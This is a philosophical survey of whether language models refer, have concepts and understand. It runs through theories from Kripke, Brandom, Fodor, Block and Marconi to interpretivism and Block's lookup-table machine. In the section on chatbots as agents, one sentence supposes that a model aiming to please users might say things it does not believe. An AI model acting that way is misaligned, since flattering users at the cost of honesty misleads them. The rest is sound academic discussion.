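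Pronouns raise the same problem, as does "tall", which can mean tall for a person or tall for a five-year-old. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that intentions are necessary for all words, since any mark could mean anything under some convention. Because they think language models lack such intentions, even implicit ones, they conclude that the models' outputs mean nothing. They say readers supply "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. This pretence can be very useful. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, a reader who takes "bats" to mean the animals learns something.

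The weak point is the claim that models have nothing like an implicit intention. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, Sita's intention requires no conscious thought. She has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, and what she means depends on which concept leads her to speak. They say that a language model encodes "bat" with the same vector whatever it means, but this is true only of the initial vector, before the model's layers add context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of the language model BERT that found separate clusters of vectors for an ambiguous word's different senses. A model can therefore have different states for the two kinds of bat.

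Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still ask what makes one of those states about mammals, since vectors are also open to many interpretations. The question is fair, but it applies equally to words with only one meaning.

### Libraries and photocopiers

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people know. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald develop this comparison into a view they call bibliotechnism, on which models pass on human knowledge but have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, any meaning in a model's text must come from text that people wrote.

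A photocopy inherits its meaning from the person who wrote the original. Even if the wind blows a page of a biography into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. But language models also produce sentences nobody has written before. If a program picked words one at a time, at random, from its training text, each word would refer just as a photocopied word does. Yet if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because only chance had put the words together.

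A program that swaps the names in existing sentences might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably keeps the structure of the original. Lederman and Mahowald think that language models do something similar on a larger scale. The models reliably produce text that people can understand because they learned from such text, and they would have produced gibberish if trained on gibberish. This dependence is why the new sentences they form from inherited words are meaningful.

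Hattiangadi and Schoubye also count Pepp (2025) among the defenders of derived meaning. They reply to this view by imagining a language with all the sentences of English, in the same patterns, but with wildly different meanings. A model trained on it would have the same weights and produce the same sentences as a model trained on English. They infer that models respond to patterns and not to whether anyone could understand the text. The example shows that a model's inner workings do not determine which of the two languages it is using. But anyone who accepts the Twin Earth example already thinks that speakers can be alike on the inside and refer to different things, and can say that the second model's sentences mean whatever they mean to the people who wrote its training text.

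### Names that a model invents

A newly invented name has no earlier uses to inherit its reference from. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts about them. It wrote that "Marion Starlight" played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a task in which a model draws a picture with typed characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

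A supporter of bibliotechnism might look for some person whose intentions give the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The people who gave feedback in posttraining.** Models that have not gone through this stage probably do well enough at the task for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
- **The developers.** Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's new names referred to anything. This is also a difficulty for Wheeler's appeal to design.
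- **The person who wrote the prompt.** The same prompt could have come from a random process, and the model's answer would seem just as meaningful.
- **The reader.** In *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever let a text's meaning depend on what an interpreter could come to know from it. But suppose a species of frog croaked only before rain, with a croak that sounded like "rain". People could learn about the weather from it, yet the croak would not be a word for rain.

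According to interpretivism, the view that a system has whatever attitudes best explain its behaviour, language models may have intentions of their own. If they do, the problem disappears. Lederman and Mahowald take this as some evidence that models do have intentions, though they are also somewhat sympathetic to the view that the invented names do not refer.

Kripke also allowed people to introduce a name by description, and Koch thinks a language model could in principle do the same. GPT-4 described Marion Starlight in existing words, which may already refer by inheritance, and the description roughly fits Robespierre. Someone would still have to explain why this counts as naming a real person rather than starting a story about an imaginary one. If that can be explained, the new name's reference depends on the model's information in a way that an old name's does not. If GPT-4 had got nearly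 all the facts wrong, "Marion Starlight" might have referred to nobody, whereas "Peano" refers to Peano even in Luke's message.

### Reference as a profile of uses

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that a word's history can connect it with a thing but thinks the usual picture of a single link between them leaves out too much. Nobody can inspect such a link in another person's mind, so we judge whether someone is referring to Paris by how she uses the word, which cases she distinguishes, whether she accepts corrections and how she continues the conversation. Rhee calls the whole pattern a referential profile. It includes descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings and social uses, through which speakers converge on the same thing.

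The profile is meant to explain what the history does not, such as how a speaker refers to Paris, France, in one conversation and Paris, Texas, in another. Human practice leaves traces of these profiles in text, and training turns those traces into numerical relations inside a model. Rhee claims only that models may have a derivative kind of reference and denies that they acquire it through understanding.

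If reference required a rich profile, Luke could hardly refer to Peano, since all he has is one false sentence. Referring would then involve a good deal of understanding, but only because the definition of reference included abilities, such as explaining and drawing inferences, that many people regard as part of understanding. Rhee does not go that far and keeps the historical account, on which Luke does refer.

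### What inherited reference means for the criterion

Inherited reference is not enough for understanding. If Kripke and Putnam are right, a person can refer to elms and understand almost nothing about them. Photocopiers are an even clearer case, if printed words refer. The word "elm" on a photocopied page of a botany book refers to elms, but nobody thinks the photocopier understands trees.

A defender can answer that the criterion requires *reliable* reference. The person who confuses elms with beeches cannot pick out elms correctly, and the photocopier does not apply the word to anything. The defender is right that these examples do not refute the criterion as it stands, because inherited reference gives a speaker something to be right or wrong about but does not make her right.

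The defender can even use inherited reference to answer the frog's problem, which COREF raises again because its symbol for squares is also a perfect symbol for rectangles that are nearly square. English speakers use "square" for squares, and by that standard COREF is wrong when it applies the word to a rectangle 10 cm wide and 10.9 cm long. On this version of the criterion, tests measure how well the system picks out the property fixed by the community's usage.

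However, understanding then depends entirely on the ability to tell things apart, and a person can borrow that ability too. Suppose the woman who confuses elms with beeches sends a photograph to a botanist whenever she wants to name a tree. She will be right almost every time, in woods, parks and gardens. Armstrong lets a person use instruments to find out the temperature, so her belief that a tree is an elm should count as a good symbol for elms. Yet she understands elms hardly any better than before. The defender could exclude help from other people, but would then have to explain why a botanist is different from a thermometer. It seems more natural to say that the woman and the botanist together form a system that understands elms, and that the criterion gives the wrong result when applied to her alone.

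A language model that answers from its training is more like someone who has studied the botanist's books than like this woman, because it can use what it learned without consulting anyone. If it can distinguish elms from beeches in written descriptions of their leaves and bark, it reliably picks out elms across that range of situations, which the woman cannot do by herself. But a model that takes only text could not point to an elm in a wood. Sharing the word "elm" with botanists does not settle which of these abilities the criterion should test.

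## The view that having a concept requires being able to reason with it

Some philosophers think that having a concept requires being able to reason with it, so reliably sorting things into kinds is not enough. Telling elms from beeches is only sorting, whether one does it in a wood or from written descriptions. If these philosophers are right, a machine could pick out a property without ever making a mistake and still have no concept of it.

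### Brandom's parrot

Robert Brandom's *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* describes a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. In a sense, the parrot classifies what it sees. In the same sense, a thermostat classifies rooms as cold or warm, and a lump of iron classifies its surroundings as damp or dry by rusting in some and not in others. Nobody thinks that iron has a concept of dampness, so having a concept must require more than responding reliably.

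Brandom takes his account of the difference from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. A person who reports that a ball is red knows, at least in practice, what follows from the report and what the report follows from. "That's red" follows from "That's scarlet", implies "That's coloured" and rules out "That's green". The parrot makes none of these connections, so its words mean nothing to it, even though people can learn something from them.

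Many of these inferences depend on what the words mean, not on logical form. "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" implies "Princeton is east of Pittsburgh", and anyone who rejected that inference would not have mastered "west" and "east". So nobody can have only one concept, because having a concept partly consists in connecting it with others.

In *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, Nelson (2020) recalls a similar argument about pigeons. In 1976, researchers reported that pigeons could distinguish photographs with trees from photographs without. Two critics replied that a person could learn to sort distributors from other car engine parts by shape, but would not gain the concept of a distributor by doing so.

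A supporter of the referential-success criterion has a good answer to the engine example. Someone who sorts distributors by shape alone will miss one with an unusual shape, while a mechanic who knows what distributors do may recognise it, so the sorter fails in more situations. The parrot is a harder case, because red things have no hidden function to discover. A person can work out that a white ball looks red only because the lamp is red, but better eyes might correct for the lamp without reasoning. A parrot with such eyes would identify red things correctly everywhere without knowing that red is a colour.

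Alex, an African grey parrot, could do more than the parrot in Brandom's example. Irene Pepperberg worked with him for thirty years, and he learned labels for more than fifty objects, seven colours, five shapes and quantities up to six. Nelson suspects that Alex's colour words would not convince Brandom that he had concepts, so she relies on his number words instead. Frege observed that "how many?" always means "how many of what?" If a tray holds two green blocks and three red ones, the answer is five for blocks and two for green blocks. Nelson argues that Alex could answer only by connecting a number with the category he was counting, which is the kind of connection between concepts that Brandom requires.

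Experimenters can therefore test Brandom's condition, but it is less clear that Alex met it. A simple program can count green blocks by running a green-block detector and adding one each time it fires, and few people would call that reasoning.

### Fodor's atomism

Fodor, in *Having Concepts* (2004), rejected the idea that having a concept is being able to sort things or draw inferences. On his view, to have the concept of a dog is to be able to think about dogs as such. The words "as such" matter because, if dogs are Granny's favourite animals, someone could think about dogs by thinking about Granny's favourite animals, without having the concept of a dog. Behind this view is atomism, the principle that having one concept never requires having any other (quoted in Stainton and Viger 2000).

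For Fodor, a thought is about dogs and not foxes because of a lawlike link between dogs and a state of the thinker, which his conditions of asymmetric dependence were meant to describe. *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts* (Horsey, 2006) explains that, on this theory, such links alone determine a concept's content. The parrot therefore has the concept of red if one of its states has the right link to red things and it can think with that state, even if it cannot infer that red things are coloured. Among theories of concept possession, this one is closest to the referential-success criterion, since neither requires any inference.

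Even so, Fodor did not equate having a concept with being able to sort things well. Nobody can sort every dog from everything else, because some dogs died long ago and left no trace. It would be more sensible to require only recognising typical dogs in good conditions, but what counts as good conditions does not carry over when concepts combine. Fodor's invented example is the night-flying bluebird. Blue things are easiest to spot in daylight, and things that fly at night are easiest to spot at night, so being good at spotting both does not give anyone a way to spot the bird. Yet anyone who has the separate concepts can think about night-flying bluebirds straight away.

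This argument doesn't refute the criterion, which treats reliable sorting as sufficient for understanding but not necessary. Another of Fodor's arguments is a stronger objection. Someone who sorts dogs from other animals by their barking may have only the concept of a thing that barks. A dog that never barks would reveal this, but no example could separate a triangle from a closed figure with three sides, since every possible triangle is such a figure. A person might sort shapes by counting angles and never think about sides, so even perfect sorting in every possible situation would not show which concept the person was using.

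The same example is awkward for Fodor, because any law that links triangles to a state also links three-sided figures to it. He could say that the two thoughts have different parts, since one contains the concept of an angle and the other the concept of a side. That is plausible, but it explains the difference by something inside the thinker, not just the link with the world.

### Peacocke and Evans

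Christopher Peacocke tried to state, concept by concept, what a thinker must do to have it. His clearest example is conjunction, the concept that English speakers express with "and". To have this concept, C, a thinker must find three steps "primitively compelling", which roughly means accepting them without needing a further reason:

- from p and q, taken separately, to p C q
- from p C q to p
- from p C q to q

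To have the concept of an observable property such as red, a thinker might have to both recognise red things in good light and find the step from "red" to "coloured" compelling. Brandom's parrot would meet only the first requirement.

Fodor doubted that the approach works even for "and". Peacocke adds that the thinker must accept the steps because of their form. If the form is the thinker's reason, then the thinker must already recognise conjunctions as conjunctions, and the definition is circular. If the form only has to cause the thinker to accept the steps, the definition no longer seems circular. Fodor thought this reading failed too, but a functionalist could reasonably accept it. His other worry is harder to answer. "And" does not refer to anything, so an account of it based on inference alone may not extend to words that do refer, such as "tree".

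Gareth Evans's generality constraint, from 1982, requires less than Brandom's condition. Under this constraint, anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" must also be able to think "a is G". A person who can think that the ball is red and that the box is heavy can also think that the ball is heavy. Brandom's parrot fails the constraint because its one response has no parts that it can reuse in other responses. The constraint doesn't require the thinker to know what follows from the new thought, so a system could meet Evans's condition and fail Brandom's.

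Fodor agreed that human thought has this kind of flexibility. He noted that a mind that can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. But he regarded this as a psychological law, not part of the definition of having a concept.

Researchers have tested something close to Evans's condition in language models. They train a network on an artificial dataset in which, for example, a word appears only as the subject of sentences, and then test it on sentences where the word is the object. Millière and Buckner report that transformers, the kind of network behind current chatbots, are almost perfect at putting known words into familiar structures. In work from 2022, transformers failed almost completely when the test required new structures, such as phrases nested more deeply than any in training. Later work traced part of that failure to accidental features of the test material,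 and performance improved significantly once researchers removed them. Evans's condition mostly concerns the first ability, so transformers do well on the part of it that can be observed. It remains open whether a network that produces "the ball is heavy" is thereby thinking that the ball is heavy.

### Burge's patient

In 1979 Tyler Burge described a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a lot about it, including that it is painful and that he has it in his wrists and fingers. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts this and asks what else might be wrong.

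Burge held that the patient had a false belief about arthritis. If the patient's concept had also covered pains in the thigh, what he said might have been true, and the doctor would not have been correcting him. Burge also imagined a community that applied the word "arthritis" to a wider range of ailments, including the patient's. There, a man with the same bodily history would have had a different concept and a true belief. What the patient is talking about depends partly on other speakers, as it does for people who confuse elms with beeches.

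The example is a problem for any theory that requires complete mastery of a concept. The patient cannot tell arthritis from some other ailments, and he doesn't make an inference that nearly defines the word. Brandom can accept that the patient has the concept, because he requires only some of the right inferences, and the patient makes many. A follower of Peacocke could say that the patient has the concept only partly.

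Burge's patient also shows how depending on experts differs from what the parrot does. He treats the doctor's remark as a reason to give up his claim and look for another explanation of the pain. A trainer could stop the parrot from saying "red" to orange things, but that would only change its response. Deferring to experts therefore seems to require some reasoning, even though it makes up for reasoning the person cannot do alone.

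### Conceptual role semantics

Brandom thinks of reasoning as a public practice in which people ask for and give reasons. Conceptual role semantics, a related theory, focuses on what happens inside the thinker. Block (1998) defines it in *Semantics, conceptual role* as the view that a representation's meaning is its role in perception, thought and decision-making, including the effects it would have had if other states had been different.

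A thought's conceptual role includes its effects on inferences and decisions but not, say, its effects on the thinker's health. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, compares conceptual role to the culinary role of herring, which includes their part in human dining but not any amusement they may occasionally give penguins.

Block's own example is a system that contains the sentence "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". The arrow means "if ... then" if other sentences affect the system in the right ways:

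- "Felix is a cat" tends to make it write "Felix is an animal".
- "Felix is not an animal" tends to make it write "Felix is not a cat".
- The question "Is Felix an animal?" tends to start a search for "Felix is a cat".

The theory fits scientific terms particularly well. Physics students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" by using them together to solve problems, since the terms have no definitions in simpler words.

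Supporters disagree over how far the role extends. On Block's version, the role lies entirely inside the body, and a second factor connects the representation with things in the world. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" share the second factor because they are about the same man, but their internal roles differ, which explains how someone can believe one and not the other. On Gilbert Harman's version, a single role extends to the objects a person sees and handles.

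### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, used this theory to argue that a model trained only on text can capture important aspects of meaning. They point out that people have many meaningful concepts with no clear referent, such as justice and wit. People also have concepts of things that nobody has built, such as an aphid-sized accordion, or that nobody could build, such as a perpetual motion machine. There is no king of San Francisco, yet people can work out that if there were one, he would live in the Presidio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents Piantadosi and Hill's argument as one of three main replies to sceptics.

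These examples show that a concept can be meaningful without having a referent, but not that a system could have meaningful concepts if none of them referred to anything. "Aphid-sized accordion" makes sense to people who already have concepts of aphids and accordions. The examples also don't count against the referential-success criterion, which is about properties. Being a perpetual motion machine is a property even though nothing has it, and an engineer can reliably say that each proposed machine lacks it.

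Piantadosi and Hill point out that a postage stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house or, for intelligent ants, be a smell. People recognise all of these as stamps because they know that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that reference cannot determine the concept, since nobody has considered all the possible stamps. That doesn't follow, because a word can apply to things nobody has thought of. But the example does suggest that reliably picking out stamps in unfamiliar situations depends on knowing how stamps relate to payment and letters. If so, a criterion of reliable reference across a wide enough range of situations will also require a good deal of reasoning, at least for concepts like this one.

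According to Piantadosi and Hill, text can teach these relations because people used the same concepts to write it. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. As evidence, they cite a 2021 study in which models trained on text recovered much of how colours resemble one another. Other researchers had matched words across two languages from the relations within each language, without knowing any of the translations in advance.

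Their claim is more modest than their title, because they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. They also admit that Bender and Koller's octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, and compare it to people who could not identify water by its chemical composition. But those people could identify water by looking at it or drinking it, whereas the octopus has no way to recognise a coconut.

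### Objections to conceptual role semantics

If a concept's meaning depends on all its connections, any difference in belief changes that meaning. Two people who disagree about whether cats make good pets would have different concepts of a cat, so they would not really be disagreeing. This is the problem of holism. It also makes it hard to explain how people change their minds because, as Block notes elsewhere, a sentence someone comes to reject would no longer mean what it did when they accepted it.

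One reply is that only some connections matter. Block (1996), in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, gives the example of defining "chase" as "try to catch". Fodor thought this reply needed a principled way to separate inferences that are part of a word's meaning from those that merely reflect beliefs, and that nobody had found one. Block preferred to replace sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity, which Fodor also rejected. It also seems unclear how to compare two networks that share no concepts. The work on translation partly answers this, since it matched words by their relations alone. It probably succeeded because speakers of both languages live in the same world and write about many of the same things.

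Another objection is that conceptual roles do not determine what would make a sentence true. "Water is wet" may have the same role in the minds of people on Earth and Twin Earth, but it is about a different liquid on each planet. Fodor compared a purely internal version of the theory to saying that "Napoleon won at Waterloo" means a set of instructions for finding that sentence in a library, because following those instructions leads only to more words, not to Napoleon.

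Block's second factor and Harman's longer roles both supply the missing connection, but conceptual role is then no longer a complete alternative to reference. For a language model, that connection might come from earlier speakers or from training that rewards true answers. Fodor and Ernest Lepore also asked what keeps Block's two factors matched, and whether a sentence could have the inferential role of "Water is greenish" but be true only if 3 is a prime number. Block replied that anyone who believes in both inferential roles and truth conditions faces this question, whether or not they count both as parts of meaning.

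Rapaport, whose defence of syntax resembles this theory, argues in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* that the internal factor is enough to explain how someone understands language, and that truth conditions belong to an outside observer's view. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain how a system produces sensible answers. It is less helpful for deciding whether the system understands cats, because that question is partly about what its concept of a cat applies to.

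A text-only model also seems to lack part of a concept's role. Millière and Buckner point out that Block's conceptual roles connect sensory inputs with behaviour, and that language models have neither in any straightforward sense. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) looks for a way to ground the meanings of such models, but it too accepts that theories based on inference require some interaction with the world, such as pointing and saying "this is a cat".

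Piantadosi and Hill answer that adding a sense makes a concept richer but does not turn a meaningless concept into a meaningful one. "Water" already had a meaning before chemists discovered its composition. They also cite a 2021 finding that models trained on text needed only a few examples to align their words with a domain such as colour. If that holds more widely, a text-only model already has most of the structure and is missing relatively few links between its words and such domains. This supports their view that such a model has part of a concept, but not the claim that it has all of Block's conceptual role.

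It is also unclear whether the connections in a language model count as inferences. A model may find "letter" probable after "stamp" without treating one claim as a reason for another. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that models take part in inferential practice because their answers support some conclusions, block others and change in response to correction. But he distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. Unlike a model, a person who makes a claim takes on a commitment and can be held to account for it. A text-only model therefore comes much closer to having concepts than Brandom's parrot, but it falls short if having them requires responsibility for what one says.

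### Marconi's two competences

The philosopher Diego Marconi accommodates both demands by dividing knowledge of words into two kinds. Referential competence is the ability to apply a word to the right things, as when someone names an animal or fetches the right tool. Inferential competence is the ability to connect the word with other words, for example by defining it, giving a synonym, or concluding that a cat is an animal. Brandom's parrot has some referential competence with "red" but no inferential competence, while a text-only model has the reverse. Researchers have looked for the same division in patients with brain damage.

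Marconi thought that neither ability could replace the other. In the 1990s he argued that the language systems of the time failed to understand because they could not relate words to the world. Even an ideal system of that kind, which could infer "There is an animal on the mat" from "There is a cat on the mat", could not look at the mat to see whether either sentence was true. People can, and Marconi concluded that semantic competence requires the recognition abilities they use to do so.

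He therefore thought artificial vision would make a real difference, since the system could check some sentences for itself. He pointed out, much as Rapaport did, that Searle's objection that a camera only adds symbols would apply to human eyes too.

This is a good reply to Searle, but the argument about recognition is more convincing for a vocabulary as a whole than for each word in it, since nobody recognises a quark by sight. Marconi's conclusion is plausible if only some words need a direct connection with the world, as in Harnad's account of grounding.

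### Four cases compared

In the table, the parrot and the image classifier can only produce labels. The text-only model reasons well in words but has no camera, and the person who defers to experts is Burge's patient. Some entries apply a theory to a case its author did not discuss.

| Theory | Parrot: "red" | Image classifier: "cat" | Text-only model: "cat" | Patient: "arthritis" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
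| Referential-success criterion | Understands, where it is reliable | Understands, for the kinds of picture it gets right | Understands, for descriptions it sorts reliably | No verdict where he is unreliable |
| Fodor's atomism | Has the concept if the lawlike link is right and it can think with the state | Same conditions as the parrot | Depends on whether the link can run through human writers | Has it if the link can run through doctors |
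| Peacocke's conditions | Lacks it if inference is required | Lacks it if inference is required | Lacks it if visual recognition is required | Has it only partly |
| Evans's constraint | Lacks it, as it cannot recombine | Lacks it, as it cannot recombine | Has it if producing new combinations counts as thinking | Has it |
| Brandom's inferential view | Lacks it | Lacks it | Disputed, as it may not own its claims | Has it |
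| Block's two factors | Almost no internal role | Almost no internal role | Rich internal role, but weak links with perception and action | Has both, with help from experts |
| Burge's social view | Lacks it, as it does not defer to speakers | Lacks it, as it does not defer to speakers | Depends on whether it belongs to the community | Has it, but understands it incompletely |
| Marconi's two competences | Referential only | Referential only | Inferential, with no visual recognition | Some of each |

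## The view that understanding is whatever best explains behaviour

Interpretivists hold that a system understands cats if treating it as understanding cats explains and predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. Brandom, Fodor and Marconi instead each set a requirement for having a concept, such as a grasp of inferences or a link to things in the world.

### Beliefs and desires as a package

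This view, called interpretivism, comes mainly from the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, who developed it for beliefs and desires. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever has to be true for those actions to promote those goals. This resembles Papineau's account of belief, but it does not depend on a history of selection. Swampman behaves exactly like the man he duplicates, so on this view he has beliefs about coffee from his first day. Interpretivism differs from functionalism in that internal states do not matter directly.

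An interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together. A woman who picks up an umbrella on her way out may expect rain, or she may want to return it to a friend. If she walks to the friend's house under a clear sky and comes back without it, the second explanation is better.

Davidson held that an interpreter must assume that people are mostly right about the world, since a mistake makes sense only against a background of true beliefs. We can say that someone who calls a fox a cat has made a mistake because she usually identifies cats correctly. Dennett put more weight on prediction. An opponent predicts a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and looking for its best move, rather than by tracing its circuits. Dennett thought that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs.

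The referential-success criterion is much narrower, because it concerns how well a system picks out a single property. Suppose a second cat program prints "cat" for exactly the same pictures as the first, but also unlocks the cat flap for cats, orders cat food when supplies run low, and withdraws its answer when its owner explains that the animal on the sofa is a toy. Both programs do equally well by the criterion on those pictures, but an interpretivist has far more reason to say that the second understands what a cat is.

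### Whether chatbots behave like agents

For an interpretivist, a system that never acts towards a goal has no beliefs, however much information its internal states carry. This seems to count against language models, which mostly produce text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* replies that a person who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs and desires. Some models also control robot arms. Language models that work as coding agents provide stronger evidence. They break a large task into steps, edit code across several files, run tests, and change their plans when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the agent believes the fault is in a certain file and wants the tests to pass.

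The most serious difficulty is that a small change in the wording of a request can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to find one set of goals that explains it all. One reply is that each conversation involves a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the behaviour. But a model with that goal might often say things it did not believe, and its answers would then be weaker evidence of what it understood. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* concludes that the evidence does not yet settle whether models have beliefs and desires.

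### Cappelen and Dever's argument

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, also start from behaviour, but they treat it as evidence of understanding and do not define understanding by it. Their argument has three steps:

1. **Observation.** ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. If someone asks it for the capital of France, it says Paris. If it names the wrong author for a book and the user corrects it, it admits the mistake and changes its answer.
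2. **Links between capacities.** Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows something also believes it. Answering is an action, actions come from intentions, and intentions involve goals. Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.
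3. **Conclusion.** ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with knowledge, beliefs, goals and plans.

Cappelen and Dever think the links are reliable enough to reason with, even if they have exceptions. They consider someone who grants that the chatbot Claude answered a question about Spain's capital but denies that Claude knows the answer. They reply that exams make sense only if correct answers show what students know. They add that, without knowledge, a long run of correct answers would look like an unexplained fluke. This second point is weaker because a critic may have another explanation for the answers.

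The first step matters most for the question of understanding, since it already includes the claim that ChatGPT understands. Cappelen and Dever think people can simply observe this. A biologist can find frogs without a theory of what makes something a frog, and Mandarin speakers can tell whether Nora speaks Mandarin by talking to her. If they are right, we can decide whether a chatbot understands a question without first settling whether Brandom's or Millikan's theory is correct.

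Cappelen and Dever answer those who doubt the observation by appealing to people's track record. They say that people hardly ever mistake a mindless thing for one with a mind, or the reverse, and they would put the success rate well above 99%. An obvious counterexample is ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that gave canned replies. They answer that it fooled people only briefly. In one transcript, a vice-president who did not know that ELIZA was a program lost patience after four of its sentences.

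This track record is weak evidence about chatbots. People acquired it by telling humans and animals apart from things like trees and refrigerators, which can't hold a conversation. Chatbots have learned from human writing to produce the signs that people rely on. *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (Titus, 2024) also cites research showing that people credit robots with minds more readily when the robots act quickly, and that a desire for company can have a similar effect, though neither is a sign of understanding.

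### Whether people mean it literally

Cappelen and Dever argue that people who say "ChatGPT understood my question" mean it literally, though a sceptic may call it only a manner of speaking. Someone who says that the refrigerator is angry today will admit, if challenged, that the ice machine is faulty, but someone who says that ChatGPT explained how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by the claim and describe the directions. People can also say "Simon answered our question, and so did Claude", where the same verb applies to both and is plainly literal for Simon. Finally, people who speak loosely can usually be more precise. Someone who says that dinner will be ready in an hour could give the exact time, but someone who says that Claude answered a question has no more exact description to give.

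Mallory developed another suggestion in 2023, that chatbot users are pretending, like children who treat leaves as cups at a pretend tea party. Cappelen and Dever object that pretending takes effort, so people eventually stop, and that players can change the rules. If a stick breaks in a pretend sword fight, for example, the children can decide whether the sword has broken too, but chatbot users never decide that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" will count as a question about films.

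These are good reasons to think that people mean what they say, but people can be sincere and wrong. Cappelen and Dever accept that a collective mistake is possible, but think the practice is too widespread, consistent and stable for this to be likely. However, the belief that the sun went round the Earth was also widespread and stable, and people meant it literally.

### Block's lookup-table machine

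In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a table. A huge team of programmers writes a sensible reply to everything a questioner might say at every point in a conversation. The machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the stored reply. If the questioner could choose from 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, the table would have to cover 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations. That is far more than the number of atoms in the Earth, so nobody could build the machine. But if it existed, its conversation would be as good as a person's. According to Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, philosophers generally agree that it would not be intelligent.

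This is a serious problem for an interpretivist who counts only outward behaviour. They could accept that the machine understands, which is hard to believe, or they could say that the table explains the replies better than beliefs and desires do. The second answer is more plausible, but it means that what goes on inside a system also matters.

Cappelen and Dever avoid the problem because they treat behaviour only as evidence of understanding. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife, it is reasonable to conclude that Jones is the murderer, even though an innocent person could be in the same position. Similarly, the mere possibility of Block's machine does not make a chatbot's answers worthless as evidence. A sceptic has to show that chatbots share whatever prevents the machine from understanding.

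Millière and Buckner suggest starting from the hypothesis that a language model is a lookup table and looking for evidence against it. Language models sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text, and neural networks can memorise millions of random labels. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes two experiments that count against the hypothesis. In one, researchers trained a model on addition that wraps round, as on a clock where 9 + 5 = 2. At first it got all the training examples right but did badly on new ones, as a lookup table would. After 10,000 passes through the data, it did well on new ones too. The researchers found that it had learned a general method and then removed its memorised answers. In the other experiment, Othello-GPT played just as well from an opening move that the researchers had left out of its training. Neither model was a lookup table for its task, though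 a model may still rely on memorised answers elsewhere.

### Titus's rival explanation

Titus explains how a system could behave well without understanding and without stored answers. She holds that a system understands language only if what its internal states mean helps to explain how it works and what it does. She argues that language models probably fail this condition. Because people use words meaningfully, the positions of words in text are strongly correlated with their meanings, so a model that tracks only those positions will produce text that looks meaningful. Titus thinks this explanation is better than one that credits the model with understanding, because it is simpler.

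Her main example concerns a famous psychology experiment. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and tend to judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

P(feminist and bank teller) ≤ P(bank teller)

In 2017 Bhatia found the same pattern in three sets of word vectors. The average vector for Linda's description was closer to "feminist bank teller" than to "bank teller". Bhatia suggested that something similar might underlie human judgment. Titus replies that the words in the description tend to occur near "feminist", so the result does not require a representation of what a feminist is.

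This is convincing for word vectors. Titus extends the argument to ChatGPT and expects it to apply to more advanced models, largely because their training also rewards predicting text. Millière and Buckner criticise arguments of this kind for what they call the redescription fallacy, which is concluding that a system lacks an ability because its workings can be described in simpler terms. A piano is a set of hammers striking strings, but it can still produce harmony. Describing a model as a mere next-token predictor counts against understanding only if there is evidence that such a system could not understand. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, likewise accepts that engineers train models to predict tokens but denies that this is all the models do.

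A training objective specifies what training rewards, but not how the trained model succeeds. To predict what follows "2 + 2 =", a model could store the answer or learn to add, and in the clock experiment a model moved from one method to the other. This weakens Titus's inference from how models are trained, but it does not refute her whole argument, because she also compares two explanations of what the models do and prefers the simpler one.

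### Arguments that debunk machine minds

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that facts about a model's training or mechanism explain away its apparent mind only if the explanation they provide competes with the mental one and is better. Often the two don't compete. For example, facts about nerve cells can explain why a woman reaches for a glass of water, but she may also reach for it because she is thirsty.

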